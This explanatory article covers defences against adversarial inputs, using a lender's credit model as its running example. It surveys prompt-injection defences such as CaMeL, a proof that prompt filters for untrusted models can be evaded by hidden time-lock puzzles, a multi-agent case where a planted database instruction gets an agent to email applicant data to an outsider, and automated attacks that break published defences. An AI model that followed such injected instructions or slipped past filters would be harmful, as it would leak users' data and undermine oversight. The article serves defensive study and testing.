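If every token in a text had a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity would be 20. Filtering by perplexity is suited to the random-looking strings that some automated attacks produce, but a malicious instruction in plain English has a low perplexity, and a legitimate list of account numbers has a high one. Averaging over the whole text can also hide a short passage. Adding ten tokens with a perplexity of 5,000 to a 400-token letter with a perplexity of 20 raises the overall perplexity only to about 23.

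Scoring each line separately helps with the averaging problem. But in *CodeSentinel* (2026), a line-level filter for program code scored only 0.51 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, where 1 is a perfect score. Attacks aimed at the filter lowered its score further.

### A proof about prompt filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, if time-lock puzzles exist, it is not always possible to build an efficient prompt filter for an untrusted model.

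A time-lock puzzle is a message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computing. In the standard construction, the solver must compute $a^{2^t} \bmod N$, where $N$ is the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can use a shortcut to make the puzzle quickly. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to square a number $t$ times in a row, and extra processors don't help.

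Take any source $G$ of varied, innocent prompts. The theorem states that there is a language model $M'$ and a second source $G'$, about as fast as $G$, whose prompts can make $M'$ produce harmful output. For every filter $F$ that runs much faster than $M'$,

$$\Pr[F \text{ flags a prompt from } G'] \approx \Pr[F \text{ flags a prompt from } G].$$

A filter that flags 0.05% of the innocent prompts would therefore flag about 0.05% of the harmful ones. The proof uses a puzzle hidden in the random choices used to generate an innocent-looking prompt. If the filter can compute for one second and the model for ten, the model can solve a five-second puzzle and follow the instruction inside, while the filter can't detect that the puzzle is there.

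This version depends on the gap in computing time. Ball and colleagues argue that the gap is realistic, since anyone with a trusted filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead of the model. They also prove stronger versions in which the attacker shares a secret key with the model or uses the model's public key. In those cases, even a filter with more time than the model fails, as long as it can't break the encryption. Another theorem covers filters that check the model's answers.

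These results all prove that certain models exist. They don't measure how often any filter in use fails, and they don't establish that Claude or any other deployed model would find and obey a hidden puzzle. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real, as when a flaw that had looked theoretical let a thief take more than $60 million from an Ethereum contract in 2016. This is a good reason to distrust a vendor who promises a filter for every possible model.

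The theorem also doesn't apply to some defences. Anthropic's newer classifiers partly reuse numbers that the model has already computed, so they aren't the fast, external filters it describes. A rule that stops an agent from marking incomes as verified works without having to recognise a harmful prompt.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds an agent around rules on actions. Willison (2025) describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how it grew out of his earlier proposal to use two models. In that proposal, a privileged model plans and can use tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text so that the privileged model never sees it.

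Suppose a member of staff asks the agent to email an applicant's employer and confirm the salary:

1. The privileged model sees only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: open the letter, find the employer's email address, send a question to that address.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program. It opens the letter and has the quarantined model extract the address, which must have the form of an email address.
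3. The interpreter tags the address with its source, the applicant's letter, and with a list of who may read it. These tags are called capabilities.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the policy allows email only to addresses in the lender's own directory of employers, the interpreter stops or asks the member of staff.

An instruction hidden in the letter can't add a step, because the program was complete before any model read the letter. The instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. Willison's two-model design didn't prevent this, and CaMeL adds tags and policies to address it. CaMeL doesn't protect against a forged letter with a false salary of 3,200, because the false figure is an ordinary value in an ordinary field.

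CaMeL prevents nearly all the attacks in published tests, but agents that use it complete far fewer tasks. The table's first row is the GPT-4o result that CaMeL's developers published, as quoted by Bhagwatkar and colleagues. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL on 15 open models, most of them small. The last row comes from *ActGuard*, and its task figures are for tasks under attack.

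| Models and tasks | Solved, no defence | Solved, CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 83.0% | 53.6% | 57.7% | 0% |
| 15 open models, AgentDojo | 59.4% | 24.9% | 16.7% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, open-ended tasks | 35.4% | 0% | 51.1% | 0% |

The open models used about 94,000 tokens per task with CaMeL and 28,000 without it. Many of them couldn't write a working program, and each failed attempt used more tokens. In the *ActGuard* test, a task took 212 seconds instead of 53.5. Open-ended tasks are especially hard because the agent has to settle its plan before it has read anything.

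Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models on professional tasks that several agents share. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

Part of the loss comes from the policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. CaMeL solved 67% to 71% of the tasks with the policies off and 37.5% with them on. Asking a person to approve each doubtful step would recover some tasks, but Willison warns that people who are constantly asked for approval start approving everything.

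### How far separation can go

Garby and colleagues give the most ambitious answer to the view that prompt injection can't be fixed. They agree that inspecting text for attacks is an arms race. Their alternative is a small programming language in which every value carries a label for its source, and untrusted data can't influence trusted results unless the program explicitly endorses it. They proved this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. (The guarantee leaves one gap, since untrusted data may still affect whether a program finishes.)

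Their agent solved 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, about twice the rate of CaMeL with its policies on, although the margins of error are wide because there were only 16 tasks. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

Those two failures show where David C's comparison holds. A parameterised query works because the database never needs to treat a visitor's name as a command. If someone asks an agent to pay any bill as written, the agent has to treat the bill as a command, and it cannot then distinguish a false bill from a real one by separating commands from data. Ma and colleagues similarly found that attacks were much more successful when the user let the document determine the action. The lender's staff should therefore ask the agent to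 extract a salary rather than to "deal with this letter".

On everything else, the two sides agree more than the title of David C's article suggests. His claim is about what happens inside the model. He too recommends fixed safeguards outside it, and he cites the CaMeL paper as one of the first major publications on the subject.

Separation also has to cover the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues linked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A malicious instruction planted in the database passed through two agents as data, but the third received it as part of its instructions and emailed the summary to an outsider. Passing data between agents through a separate channel stopped every attack in their tests. Garby and colleagues found a leak in CaMeL itself. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a step that depends on a secret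 changes it, but not when the program skips that step, so an unchanged variable can reveal the secret. When an agent writes free-form operating system commands, there are no typed fields to check, and *INFUSE* (2026) found that a simplified CaMeL-style rule barely changed attack success in that setting.

In CapLite, a design by Xu, Liu and Nakayama, the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text. Ordinary code then blocks any action whose recipient, amount or destination doesn't appear word for word in the user's request. The design doesn't rely on a model to write a program or policy. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded. When there was no attack, CapLite solved 28.1% of tasks, slightly more than CaMeL, and used less than a fifth as many tokens. At the lender, it would let the agent email an employer only at an address the staff member had typed. An attacker could still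 influence the wording of the email, because CapLite doesn't restrict free text.

Filters can work alongside limits on an agent's actions. *DefenseComposer* (2026) tested defences in pairs and found an average attack success rate of 7.1% when both worked only on text, and 1.7% when one restricted the agent's actions.

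## Choosing features and training before deployment

Rules, filters, detectors and limits on an agent's actions apply to a system that is already running. The lender can also make the model itself harder to fool by choosing which features it uses and which examples it learns from.

### A separate decision, with a separate threat

If the lender adds a rule that blocks applications with a stated income above 20,000 dollars a month, an engineer can switch it off the same day if it blocks the wrong people. Every application below the limit keeps its old score. Removing stated income from the model, however, changes all 100,000 scores a month, including those of people who told the truth. The lender then has to retrain the model or return to an old one to bring income back. Data scientists usually choose the model's features months before launch, perhaps before anyone responsible for security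 has seen the system.

People other than applicants can also tamper with the preparation of training data. For example, an employee working with a dishonest broker could edit the code that adds up debt payments so that it leaves out loans arranged by that broker. The broker's customers would then look less indebted than they are. This could happen even if every application were truthful, and a rule that recomputes the payment-to-income ratio with the same code would not detect it.

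Risk 2.2 in the Databricks framework covers this kind of tampering. The framework divides an AI system into four stages: data operations, model operations, deployment and serving, and the underlying platform. It places feature manipulation in the first stage and requests to a live model, which have 13 separate risks, in the third. Five of the six controls for risk 2.2 restrict access to stored features or track changes to them, and the sixth is to manage models the way teams manage code. A neighbouring risk, label flipping, covers changes to recorded outcomes, such as marking a defaulted loan as repaid. When Databricks extended the framework to agents, it left feature preparation under data operations.

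OWASP groups its defences against a single threat, evasion, by when they are applied. It labels rate limits, anomaly detection and input distortion as runtime controls, and robust model design and training on altered inputs as development-time controls. Databricks instead separates two threats. The lender needs access controls on its feature code whichever features it picks, but those controls won't help it decide whether a model should use an income figure that anyone can type in.

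### Dropping a feature

If a model doesn't use stated income, applicants gain nothing by lying about it, provided no other feature depends on it. The model also loses any information that honest answers provided, and it has to rely more on the remaining features.

Dropping features can also make evasion easier. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik studied attackers who replace one feature with another that serves the same purpose, as when a spammer writes "cash" instead of "money". A spam filter might give each of these words 2 points and block any message that scores 3 or more. A message with "money" and 1.5 points from other words would score 3.5 and be blocked. Replacing "money" with "cash" wouldn't change the score if the filter counts both words. But if its developers dropped "cash" because it added little accuracy, the swap would lower the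 score to 1.5 and the message would get through.

In 2014, Li and Vorobeychik tested how the number of features affects a classifier's error when attackers adapt, using two email collections, a set of internet advertisements and four kinds of classifier. They ranked features by how differently they occurred in the two classes, kept between 5 and 1,000 of them, and simulated attackers who were limited in how many queries they could make and how much they could change. The number of features that gave the lowest error was usually higher under attack than on ordinary data, even though extra features increase the risk of fitting the training data too closely.

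A simple remedy is to merge equivalent features, so that one feature records whether any word from a group appears. On the Enron emails, this often beat two existing methods designed to resist adversaries, but it did relatively poorly on the other email collection. A more elaborate method set the classifier's weights by predicting how attackers would respond. It did better than the alternatives on all three datasets and used more features as the attackers' query budget grew.

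Loan forms allow similar substitutions. If the form has separate boxes for card payments, car loans and "other debts", and the model gives the last box no weight because few people fill it in, an applicant can move a card payment there. Using a single feature for total debt payments prevents this, but it doesn't stop an applicant from leaving out a debt altogether.

### Selecting features by simulated attack

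Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, include resistance to attack in the selection itself. For a candidate set of features $A$, they maximise

$$G(A) + \lambda\, S(A).$$

$G$ is the accuracy without an attack, $S$ is the average number of changes it takes for a malicious input to evade the classifier, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to security. One version starts with no features. At each step, it tests each remaining feature by adding it, training a classifier and attacking that classifier, then keeps the feature that gives the highest $G + \lambda S$. Another version starts with all the features and removes them one by one.

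Suppose one candidate set gives an accuracy of 0.91 and takes two changes to evade, while another gives 0.90 and takes four. The method divides $S$ by its highest value, here 4. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the totals are 0.91 + 0.25 = 1.16 and 0.90 + 0.50 = 1.40, so the second set scores higher. It would still score higher with an accuracy of 0.70, so a badly chosen $\lambda$ could easily lead to a much less accurate model. Zhang and colleagues therefore accepted a loss of at most one percentage point in the detection rate when there is no attack.

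On spam, their method caught significantly more altered messages than ordinary feature selection did, with no statistically significant loss on unaltered ones. But an attacker who knew the selected words could still evade the classifier almost every time by changing up to 20 of them. On malicious PDF files, most of the gains were statistically significant against an attacker who had to train a substitute classifier, but few were significant against one who knew the whole classifier.

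The repeated attacks make selection slow. A possible shortcut is to check how evenly a linear classifier spreads its weights, since in theory even weights force an attacker to change more features. But across 200 classifiers, Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between this measure and the number of changes actually needed. That fits the Android study described earlier, in which the same attack defeated both the ordinary detector and one with evenly spread weights.

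### Coarser and older values

A lender can train its model on a less detailed version of a feature. If it replaces exact income with 2,000-dollar bands, the lie from 2,400 to 3,200 has no effect, because both figures fall between 2,000 and 4,000. But the band treats honest people who earn 2,100 and 3,900 alike, and someone who earns 3,950 has a strong reason to claim 4,000. Unlike a filter added later, the bands are part of training, so the model learns the average risk in each one.

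Coarser features can make a malware detector harder to evade. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) attacked PDF detectors with EvadeML. This program inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a malicious file, then runs each new version in an isolated environment to check that it still does harm. One detector, which used 135 features such as file size and counts of certain keywords, withstood the attack on only 2 of 100 files. When the researchers reduced each feature to zero or non-zero and retrained the detector, it withstood the attack on all 100. Both versions had an AUC above 99.9% on ordinary files.

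The result surprised Tong and colleagues. Perhaps an attack program can find many small improvements when the features are counts, but few when they are yes-or-no. The protection was partly specific to EvadeML, since an attack that copies the features of harmless files did better against the yes-or-no version.

Using older values makes a feature slow or expensive to change. Suppose the lender uses the average monthly salary deposit over the past six months, taken from bank records. Someone who arranges one inflated deposit of 3,200 dollars raises the average from 2,400 to only about 2,533, and would have to keep it up for six months to get the full effect. The average also understates the current income of an honest applicant whose salary rose from 2,400 to 3,200 two months ago, giving the model a figure of 2,667.

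### Scores that move in one direction

Some attackers can raise a feature's value but can't lower it. A monotonic model takes advantage of this. Let $h$ be a suspicion score, and train the model so that

$$x'_i \ge x_i \text{ for every feature } i \;\Rightarrow\; h(x') \ge h(x).$$

If adding things to a program can never lower its score, an attacker who can only add things can't hide a malicious program that already scores above the threshold. This holds for any number of additions, even if the attacker knows the model. Common decision-tree software can enforce the condition by rejecting any split that would break it.

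Incer, Theodorides, Afroz and Wagner tested the idea in 2018 on more than a million programs from the file-scanning service VirusTotal. Their monotonic classifier, which used only features suited to the condition, detected 62% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. Its detection rate was about 13% lower than that of an ordinary classifier free to use any feature. They describe this loss as the trade-off for a classifier that nobody can evade by adding features.

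Zhang and colleagues assumed that attackers could only add keywords to a PDF, because removing an object tends to corrupt the file. Their selection method therefore favoured features with higher values in malicious files, which such an attacker couldn't lower to normal levels. However, EvadeML deletes objects and tests which deletions leave the malware working. Tong and colleagues also rewrote keywords in a different character code that the PDF format permits, so the file still contained the keywords but the feature software no longer counted them. Feature values that were assumed only to rise may therefore fall when an attacker tries harder or finds a fault in the software.

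Monotonicity does not stop applicants from overstating their income, because a useful credit model must give a better score to people who earn more. To prevent this, the lender would have to forbid the score from improving with income, and the model could then no longer treat higher income as evidence of lower risk.

Account counts suit the method better. If the estimated risk can't fall when the number of open accounts or total accounts rises, nobody gains by opening an account just before applying, though closing one may still help. The condition also disadvantages young applicants, because a first credit card repaid on time may be a true sign of lower risk, and the model can no longer learn that from the counts.

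### Features an attack needs

Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if an attacker can't change it on its own without breaking the attack. One example in a PDF is the entry that runs a script when someone opens the file. They used a separate procedure to identify the conserved features, which made up 8 of the 6,087 features in a detector called SL2013, 7 of 961 in its successor Hidost, and 4 of 135 in the coarse detector described above.

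Ordinary statistics don't reliably find conserved features. When a standard method picked the 8 most useful features for SL2013, only 3 were conserved, and the resulting classifier was easy to evade. Many useful features reflect attackers' laziness, such as leaving the author field blank, and an attacker can fix those in seconds. A conserved feature may also be common in harmless files.

A classifier that used only the 8 conserved features resisted EvadeML every time, but it was too inaccurate for practical use. Set to flag 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of malicious ones. Tong and colleagues did better by keeping all the features and retraining. They altered the feature lists of malicious examples until the detector accepted them, added the altered lists to the training data with the label "malicious", trained again, and repeated the process. In one version, the alterations could change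 any feature. In another, they had to leave the conserved features alone. The table shows the percentage of 100 malicious files on which EvadeML then failed:

| Detector | Ordinary training | Retrained, any feature altered | Retrained, conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML's own output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |

Holding the conserved features fixed helped because the model no longer trained on attacks that couldn't work. Performance on ordinary files also dropped less. SL2013's AUC stayed above 99.9% and Hidost's fell to about 99.8%, though both lost some detections at very low false-positive rates, which matter most when altered inputs are rare.

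The protection in the last column, which looks best for SL2013, was narrow. Against MalGAN, an attack that only adds features, the detectors retrained on EvadeML's output mostly scored 0%, while those retrained with conserved features fixed scored 100%. Training on one known attack may therefore protect only against that attack.

Another attack exposed a weakness in the original choice of features. The detector SL2013 reads only the most common paths through a PDF's structure, and attackers inserted their script into harmless files on paths it didn't read. Li and Vorobeychik's spammer also benefits from what a detector ignores.

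The account that receives the money is the closest thing to a conserved feature at the lender. A fraud ring can invent names and incomes, but it needs to collect the loans, so the age of the receiving account and the number of other borrowers paid through it are worth including. The ring can buy or borrow accounts, but this adds to its costs. These features don't help detect an applicant who uses a real name and overstates income, because the receiving account is genuine.

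### Training on altered inputs

The retraining that Tong and colleagues used is one form of adversarial training. The general idea is to choose the model's parameters $w$ so that the worst permitted alteration does as little harm as possible:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d \in D(x)} \ell\big(h_w(x+d),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, and the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the model is. For each training example, the software searches the allowed set $D$ for the change that increases the current model's loss most, then adjusts the model to give the correct answer on the altered example. If each search takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training. OWASP warns that the amount of computation scales poorly with larger models and inputs, and that the model may overfit to the attacks used in training and fail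 to resist new ones.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* measured the effect on Lending Club data. The researchers trained on examples from projected gradient descent and tested with their own stronger attack. The table gives the percentage of bad loans that each model classified correctly afterwards, with the change from ordinary training in percentage points. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* reports these figures:

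| Model | No attack | Change | Attacked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 69.5 | +1.2 | 63.0 | +63.0 |
| TabTransformer | 73.9 | +4.4 | 70.3 | +62.4 |
| VIME | 65.5 | −1.5 | 10.4 | +8.0 |
| STG | 15.6 | −50.8 | 12.1 | −41.5 |
| TabNet | 0.0 | −67.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

RLN's accuracy under attack rose from 0.0% to 63.0%, with no loss of clean accuracy. The same treatment ruined STG, which had been the most robust of the five models, and left TabNet approving every bad loan in the test. On the botnet data, VIME's accuracy under attack rose from 40.8% to 94.0%, also with no loss of clean accuracy, while TabNet again failed, detecting almost no botnet traffic. A developer can't assume that results for one model design will carry over to another.

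Every figure in the table covers only bad loans, so a model that rejected everyone would score 100% in both columns. TabTransformer's gain of 4.4 points without an attack could mean that it became better at detecting bad loans, or only that it rejects more applicants. The lender would have to measure how many good applicants each version rejects before choosing one.

Training on altered applications is likely to increase refusals. Suppose 1,000 past applicants truthfully stated an income of 3,200 dollars and 100 of them (10%) defaulted. The lender adds copies of 100 defaulters who earned 2,400, with their income changed to 3,200. The training data now contains 200 defaults among 1,100 records at that income, or 18%, so the model raises its estimate of the risk for everyone who states it. Real applications contain far fewer lies than the training data, so the score no longer works as a probability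 of default. The lender could correct the scores afterwards or give the altered copies less weight, but either step would give liars back some of their advantage.

Strategic classification treats the problem as a game between a decision-maker and the people being classified. In the 2016 version by Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters, the decision-maker announces a rule first, and each person then changes their features if the gain exceeds the cost. Suppose a loan is worth 100 dollars to an applicant, and each 100 dollars of overstated monthly income costs 20 dollars in effort and risk. Applicants will overstate by up to 500 dollars, so a lender that wants people who really earn 2,500 should require a stated 3,000. Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal methods for a class of simple cost functions, and showed that the problem is computationally hard in general. The higher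 cut-off works only if applicants lie whenever they gain from it. An honest applicant who earns 2,700 and says so is refused, while one with the same income who overstates it gets the loan.

### Where the separation breaks down

The choices above belong to a different stage from rules and detectors, but a change on either side can disable the other.

Dropping a feature changes what the lender has to guard. If the lender removes stated income but keeps the payment-to-income ratio, an applicant who falsely enters an income of 3,200 still lowers the ratio and benefits from the lie. If it removes both, the retrained model will rely more on the remaining features, possibly including debt payments, which the applicant also enters. Understating those payments may then lower the score more than before. Every score in the lender's inventory comes from the old model, so the lender has to repeat the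 inventory after each retraining.

Rules and training data have to agree as well. Suppose the lender trains the model on alterations of up to 800 dollars a month because a rule requires a payslip for anything larger. If a manager later relaxes that rule, the model will be exposed to larger lies than it was trained on, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Databricks counts changes in how data reaches a model as a form of model drift, and warns that attackers can exploit drift to evade a system.

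Detectors need new thresholds after retraining, particularly those that read a network's internal activations. If a detector flags 1% of honest applications and the new model shifts its suspicion scores so that the old threshold flags 3%, false alarms rise from 998 to 2,994 a month. Retraining can also affect alarms based on the model's decisions. If the new model refuses 35% of applicants instead of 40%, refusals immediately fall by an eighth, which is more than half of the 20% fall that triggers the lender's alarm. For the first week, chance variation or a much smaller attack could therefore trigger it.

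OWASP recommends logging new model versions together with changes to detectors and other safeguards, which lets an investigator see which combination was in use on a given day. The lender should also test and release them as a set, and keep the old set for emergencies. Suppose last year's model expects a stated income, and the lender has since removed that question from the form. If it restored only the old model, the income field would be blank for every applicant.

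## Testing the defences and comparing them with detection alone

The lender can release its model, rules, filters and detector as a set, but it also needs to know how many altered applications would get past them. It has to attack its own system to find out. Successful attacks are the hardest to notice, so the lender can't rely on counting the attacks its staff have noticed.

### Running the test

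The tester starts by writing down what the attacker wants, what they can change and what they know. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls this a threat model and argues that without one, nobody can prove a defence's claims wrong. In the lender's case, the attacker wants to turn a refusal into an approval. They can type anything into the form, upload a forged payslip and refuse the payroll lookup, and they know every rule and how the detector works.

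A defender may keep a few things secret, provided it can replace them easily and an attacker can't work them out by using the system. For example, the lender can keep secret which unflagged applicants it will randomly ask for a payslip, because it makes a new choice each time. It can't rely on the income ceiling of 20,000 dollars staying secret, because anyone can find it by trying a few numbers.

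Next, the tester runs honest applications through the complete system and counts the wrong decisions and the honest applicants it stops. Repeating this at several alarm thresholds shows how many more false alarms come with each gain in detection. Without these counts, a defence that refuses nearly everything can look strong. *APEX* (2026), which compares defences for language-model agents, found that StackOne, a rival product, let fewer attacks through under adaptive attack largely because it became more restrictive and also blocked more legitimate work.

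The tester then attacks the whole pipeline, from the form to the decision, with every defence switched on. Random inputs aren't enough, because an attacker will search deliberately for an input that makes the system fail. If the system fails on one input in a billion, a million random inputs have only about a 0.1% chance of including a failure. Testing the model separately from the rules isn't enough either, because an attack program that ignores the rules may produce only applications that the rules would stop.

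Finally, the tester removes one layer at a time, adapts the attack to the layers that remain, and runs it again. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on ME-Net, a defence that drops random pixels from a picture, rebuilds the picture and passes it to a classifier trained on rebuilt pictures. Their attack cut the accuracy of the whole defence to 15% on CIFAR-10. When they attacked the classifier without the rebuilding step, they still couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. Most of the remaining protection therefore came from the training rather than from rebuilding each new picture.

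Another version of ME-Net was also trained on altered pictures, and its accuracy under attack was 32%. Training on altered pictures without ME-Net gives more than 40%, so adding ME-Net made the model easier to fool. This is probably because the attack used in training was too weak to find the worst alterations.

### Thirteen defences tested again

ME-Net was one of thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues chose from three leading machine-learning conferences. Almost no developers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, when Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks still got around all thirteen defences. The developers of twelve confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

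The table gives some of the results on CIFAR-10. For the detectors in the last two rows, the figures are robust accuracy when 5% of unmanipulated pictures trigger an alarm.

| Defence | Measure | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, trained on altered pictures | Accuracy under attack | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net, ordinary training | Accuracy under attack | About 35% | 15% |
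| The Odds are Odd | Altered pictures detected | 71.4% | 0% |
| Asymmetrical training, separate classifier | Robust accuracy | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical training, detectors also classify | Robust accuracy | 55% | 37% |

*The Odds are Odd* adds noise to a picture and raises an alarm if the classifier's scores change in an unusual way. It detected standard attacks because the altered picture either was so close to the boundary between two classes that noise changed the answer, or received an abnormally confident answer. Tramèr and colleagues searched for altered pictures with scores like those of an ordinary picture from another class. This cut the detection rate to 17%, and to zero when they also averaged over the noise during the search.

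The asymmetrical defence trains a separate detector for each class. Its developers tested it with a sensible adaptive attack, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence to be robust. But the developers' attack was designed to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, when an attacker only has to fool the detector for the class the classifier chooses. Targeting one class at a time was enough to lower the defence's results.

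An adaptive attack can be too weak to test a defence properly, especially if testers copy it from work on another defence. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops that attack and little else. The lender needs to test with an attack designed for its combination of rules and detector, such as one that withholds the payroll record and then searches for the smallest false income that gets the loan approved.

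*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to language models. *AutoPI* (2026) summarises results for twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Once attackers adapted, more than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the twelve. *AutoPI* adds that a test can still overstate safety if it leaves out a whole type of attack, even if it adapts the others well.

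### Signs of a faulty test

An attack can fail because the defence works or because the tester made a mistake. Some of the warning signs appeared earlier in connection with obfuscated gradients, such as a many-step attack that does worse than a single-step one. Carlini and colleagues list others:

- Doubling the number of search steps finds more altered inputs, which means the search stopped too early.
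- The attack fails even after the tester removes the defence or fixes its random numbers, so something other than the defence is stopping it.
- The model does better than guessing when the attacker may change every pixel by half the brightness range. That should be impossible, because such an attacker can turn any picture plain grey.
- The tester uses only the attack that the developers used in training.
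- The results give a success rate for each attack, but not the share of inputs that at least one attack got through.

The last fault can hide the fact that a defence fails on every application. Suppose one attack gets 50 of 100 test applications approved and another gets the other 50 approved. Each attack has a success rate of 50%, but an applicant who can choose between them can get any of the 100 approved.

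Reusing the training attack for testing is a risk for language models as well. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI built to help make its models more robust. Testing those models therefore requires other attackers too. Human testers have tried goals and settings that GPT-Red didn't train on.

A large gap between the success rates of two similar attacks is also suspicious. In the original test of one of the thirteen defences, an attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one common measure of error and more than 32% of the time with another, though the results usually differ by a few percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues looked at the code and found that it left out a standard step.

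The lender can quickly check the attack program by switching off the source checks and letting the program change every field on the form. If the program still can't get a declined application approved, it is broken. Passing all these checks doesn't prove that a test is sound, and Carlini and colleagues warn against using their list as a substitute for thinking about the particular defence.

### How much AI lowers the cost

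In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. The best automated tool of the time had been run on four of the thirteen defences they attacked. It only partly succeeded against two of those four, which their own attacks broke completely. The tool also couldn't be applied directly to detectors.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language-model agents can break defences. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and has to alter the pictures within a set limit. It succeeds if the model's accuracy falls below half its normal level. The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from research papers, plus 24 that a Google course had rewritten to be easy to study.

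| Agent | Course defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The low scores on research code partly reflect the difficulty of getting that code to run, so they don't show that the defences are strong. An earlier version, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet through each stage of attacking the defences. The model got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form, obtained usable gradients for 22 and broke 11. No agent tested there broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated release of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that the release didn't have. A lender testing its own system already has code that runs, so an agent would have less trouble.

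In the earlier version, an attempt cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At those prices, the lender could run an automated attack after every retraining, but so could anyone who obtained a copy of the system or built a similar one.

These scores date from 2025, and agents have improved since. *Claudini* (2026) reports that autonomous agents invented attack algorithms that, in tests on language models, beat all of the more than 30 existing algorithms they were compared with. Adaptive attacks can therefore now be automated, at least by attackers with full access to a model. But a failed automated attack is still weak evidence of safety. *APEX* left an automated attack called AutoDojo out of its results, rather than counting it in the defence's favour, because with a particular model it barely improved on the original fixed attacks.

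### Choosing a model by the wrong score

A lender that compares models only on unaltered data may choose one that fails under attack. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested more than 200 models for tabular data on five public datasets, using the attack from *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. The models combine five neural-network designs with different training methods and kinds of synthetic data. The results are on a public leaderboard, which is open to new models and defences.

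For each dataset, the next table shows the design that was most accurate without an attack after ordinary training. It compares that design's accuracy under attack with the best result of any design.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Constraints | Best design, no attack | Same design, attacked | Best under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 | TabTransformer, 69.5% | 7.9% | STG, 53.6% |
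| Phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | RLN, 94.4% | 10.8% | STG, 58.0% |
| Intensive-care survival | 91,713 | 186 | 31 | TabNet, 79.8% | 5.3% | RLN, 60.9% |
| Botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | RLN, 97.8% | 94.1% | TabTransformer and STG, 95.3% |
| Malware | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 | TabNet, 99.0% | 97.0% | TabNet, 97.0% |

On the first three datasets, the design that performed best without an attack did far worse under attack than another design. STG was the least accurate of the five designs on unaltered credit data but the most accurate under attack. On the malware data, the choice of design hardly mattered because every design withstood the attack.

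Once models were trained on altered inputs, their ordinary accuracy became a better predictor of their accuracy under attack. On the credit data, the correlation between the two rose from 0.15 to 0.76. Of the methods for generating synthetic data, CTGAN produced the best ordinary accuracy on every dataset, but none was always best under attack. The simplest method, which makes a new record by mixing the features of two real ones from the same class, did best in 7 of 20 comparisons.

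The attack also has to obey the data's constraints. After ordinary training, a model's resistance to attacks that ignored these constraints didn't predict its resistance to attacks that obeyed them.

Like the results from *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, the credit figures cover only bad loans, so the lender still has to measure how many good customers each model would refuse.

### Rules and detection together

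The lender can now compare its defences using assumed rates. Suppose that rules and verified sources stop 120 of the 200 altered applications a month, and that the detector catches 20% of applications designed to evade it. The 20% rate is close to the 21.5% that Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured for their image detector, but no study gives a figure for a lender like this one.

| Defences in use | Altered applications stopped | Altered applications let through |
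|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 |
| Detector alone | 40 | 160 |
| Rules and verified sources alone | 120 | 80 |
| Both | 136 | 64 |

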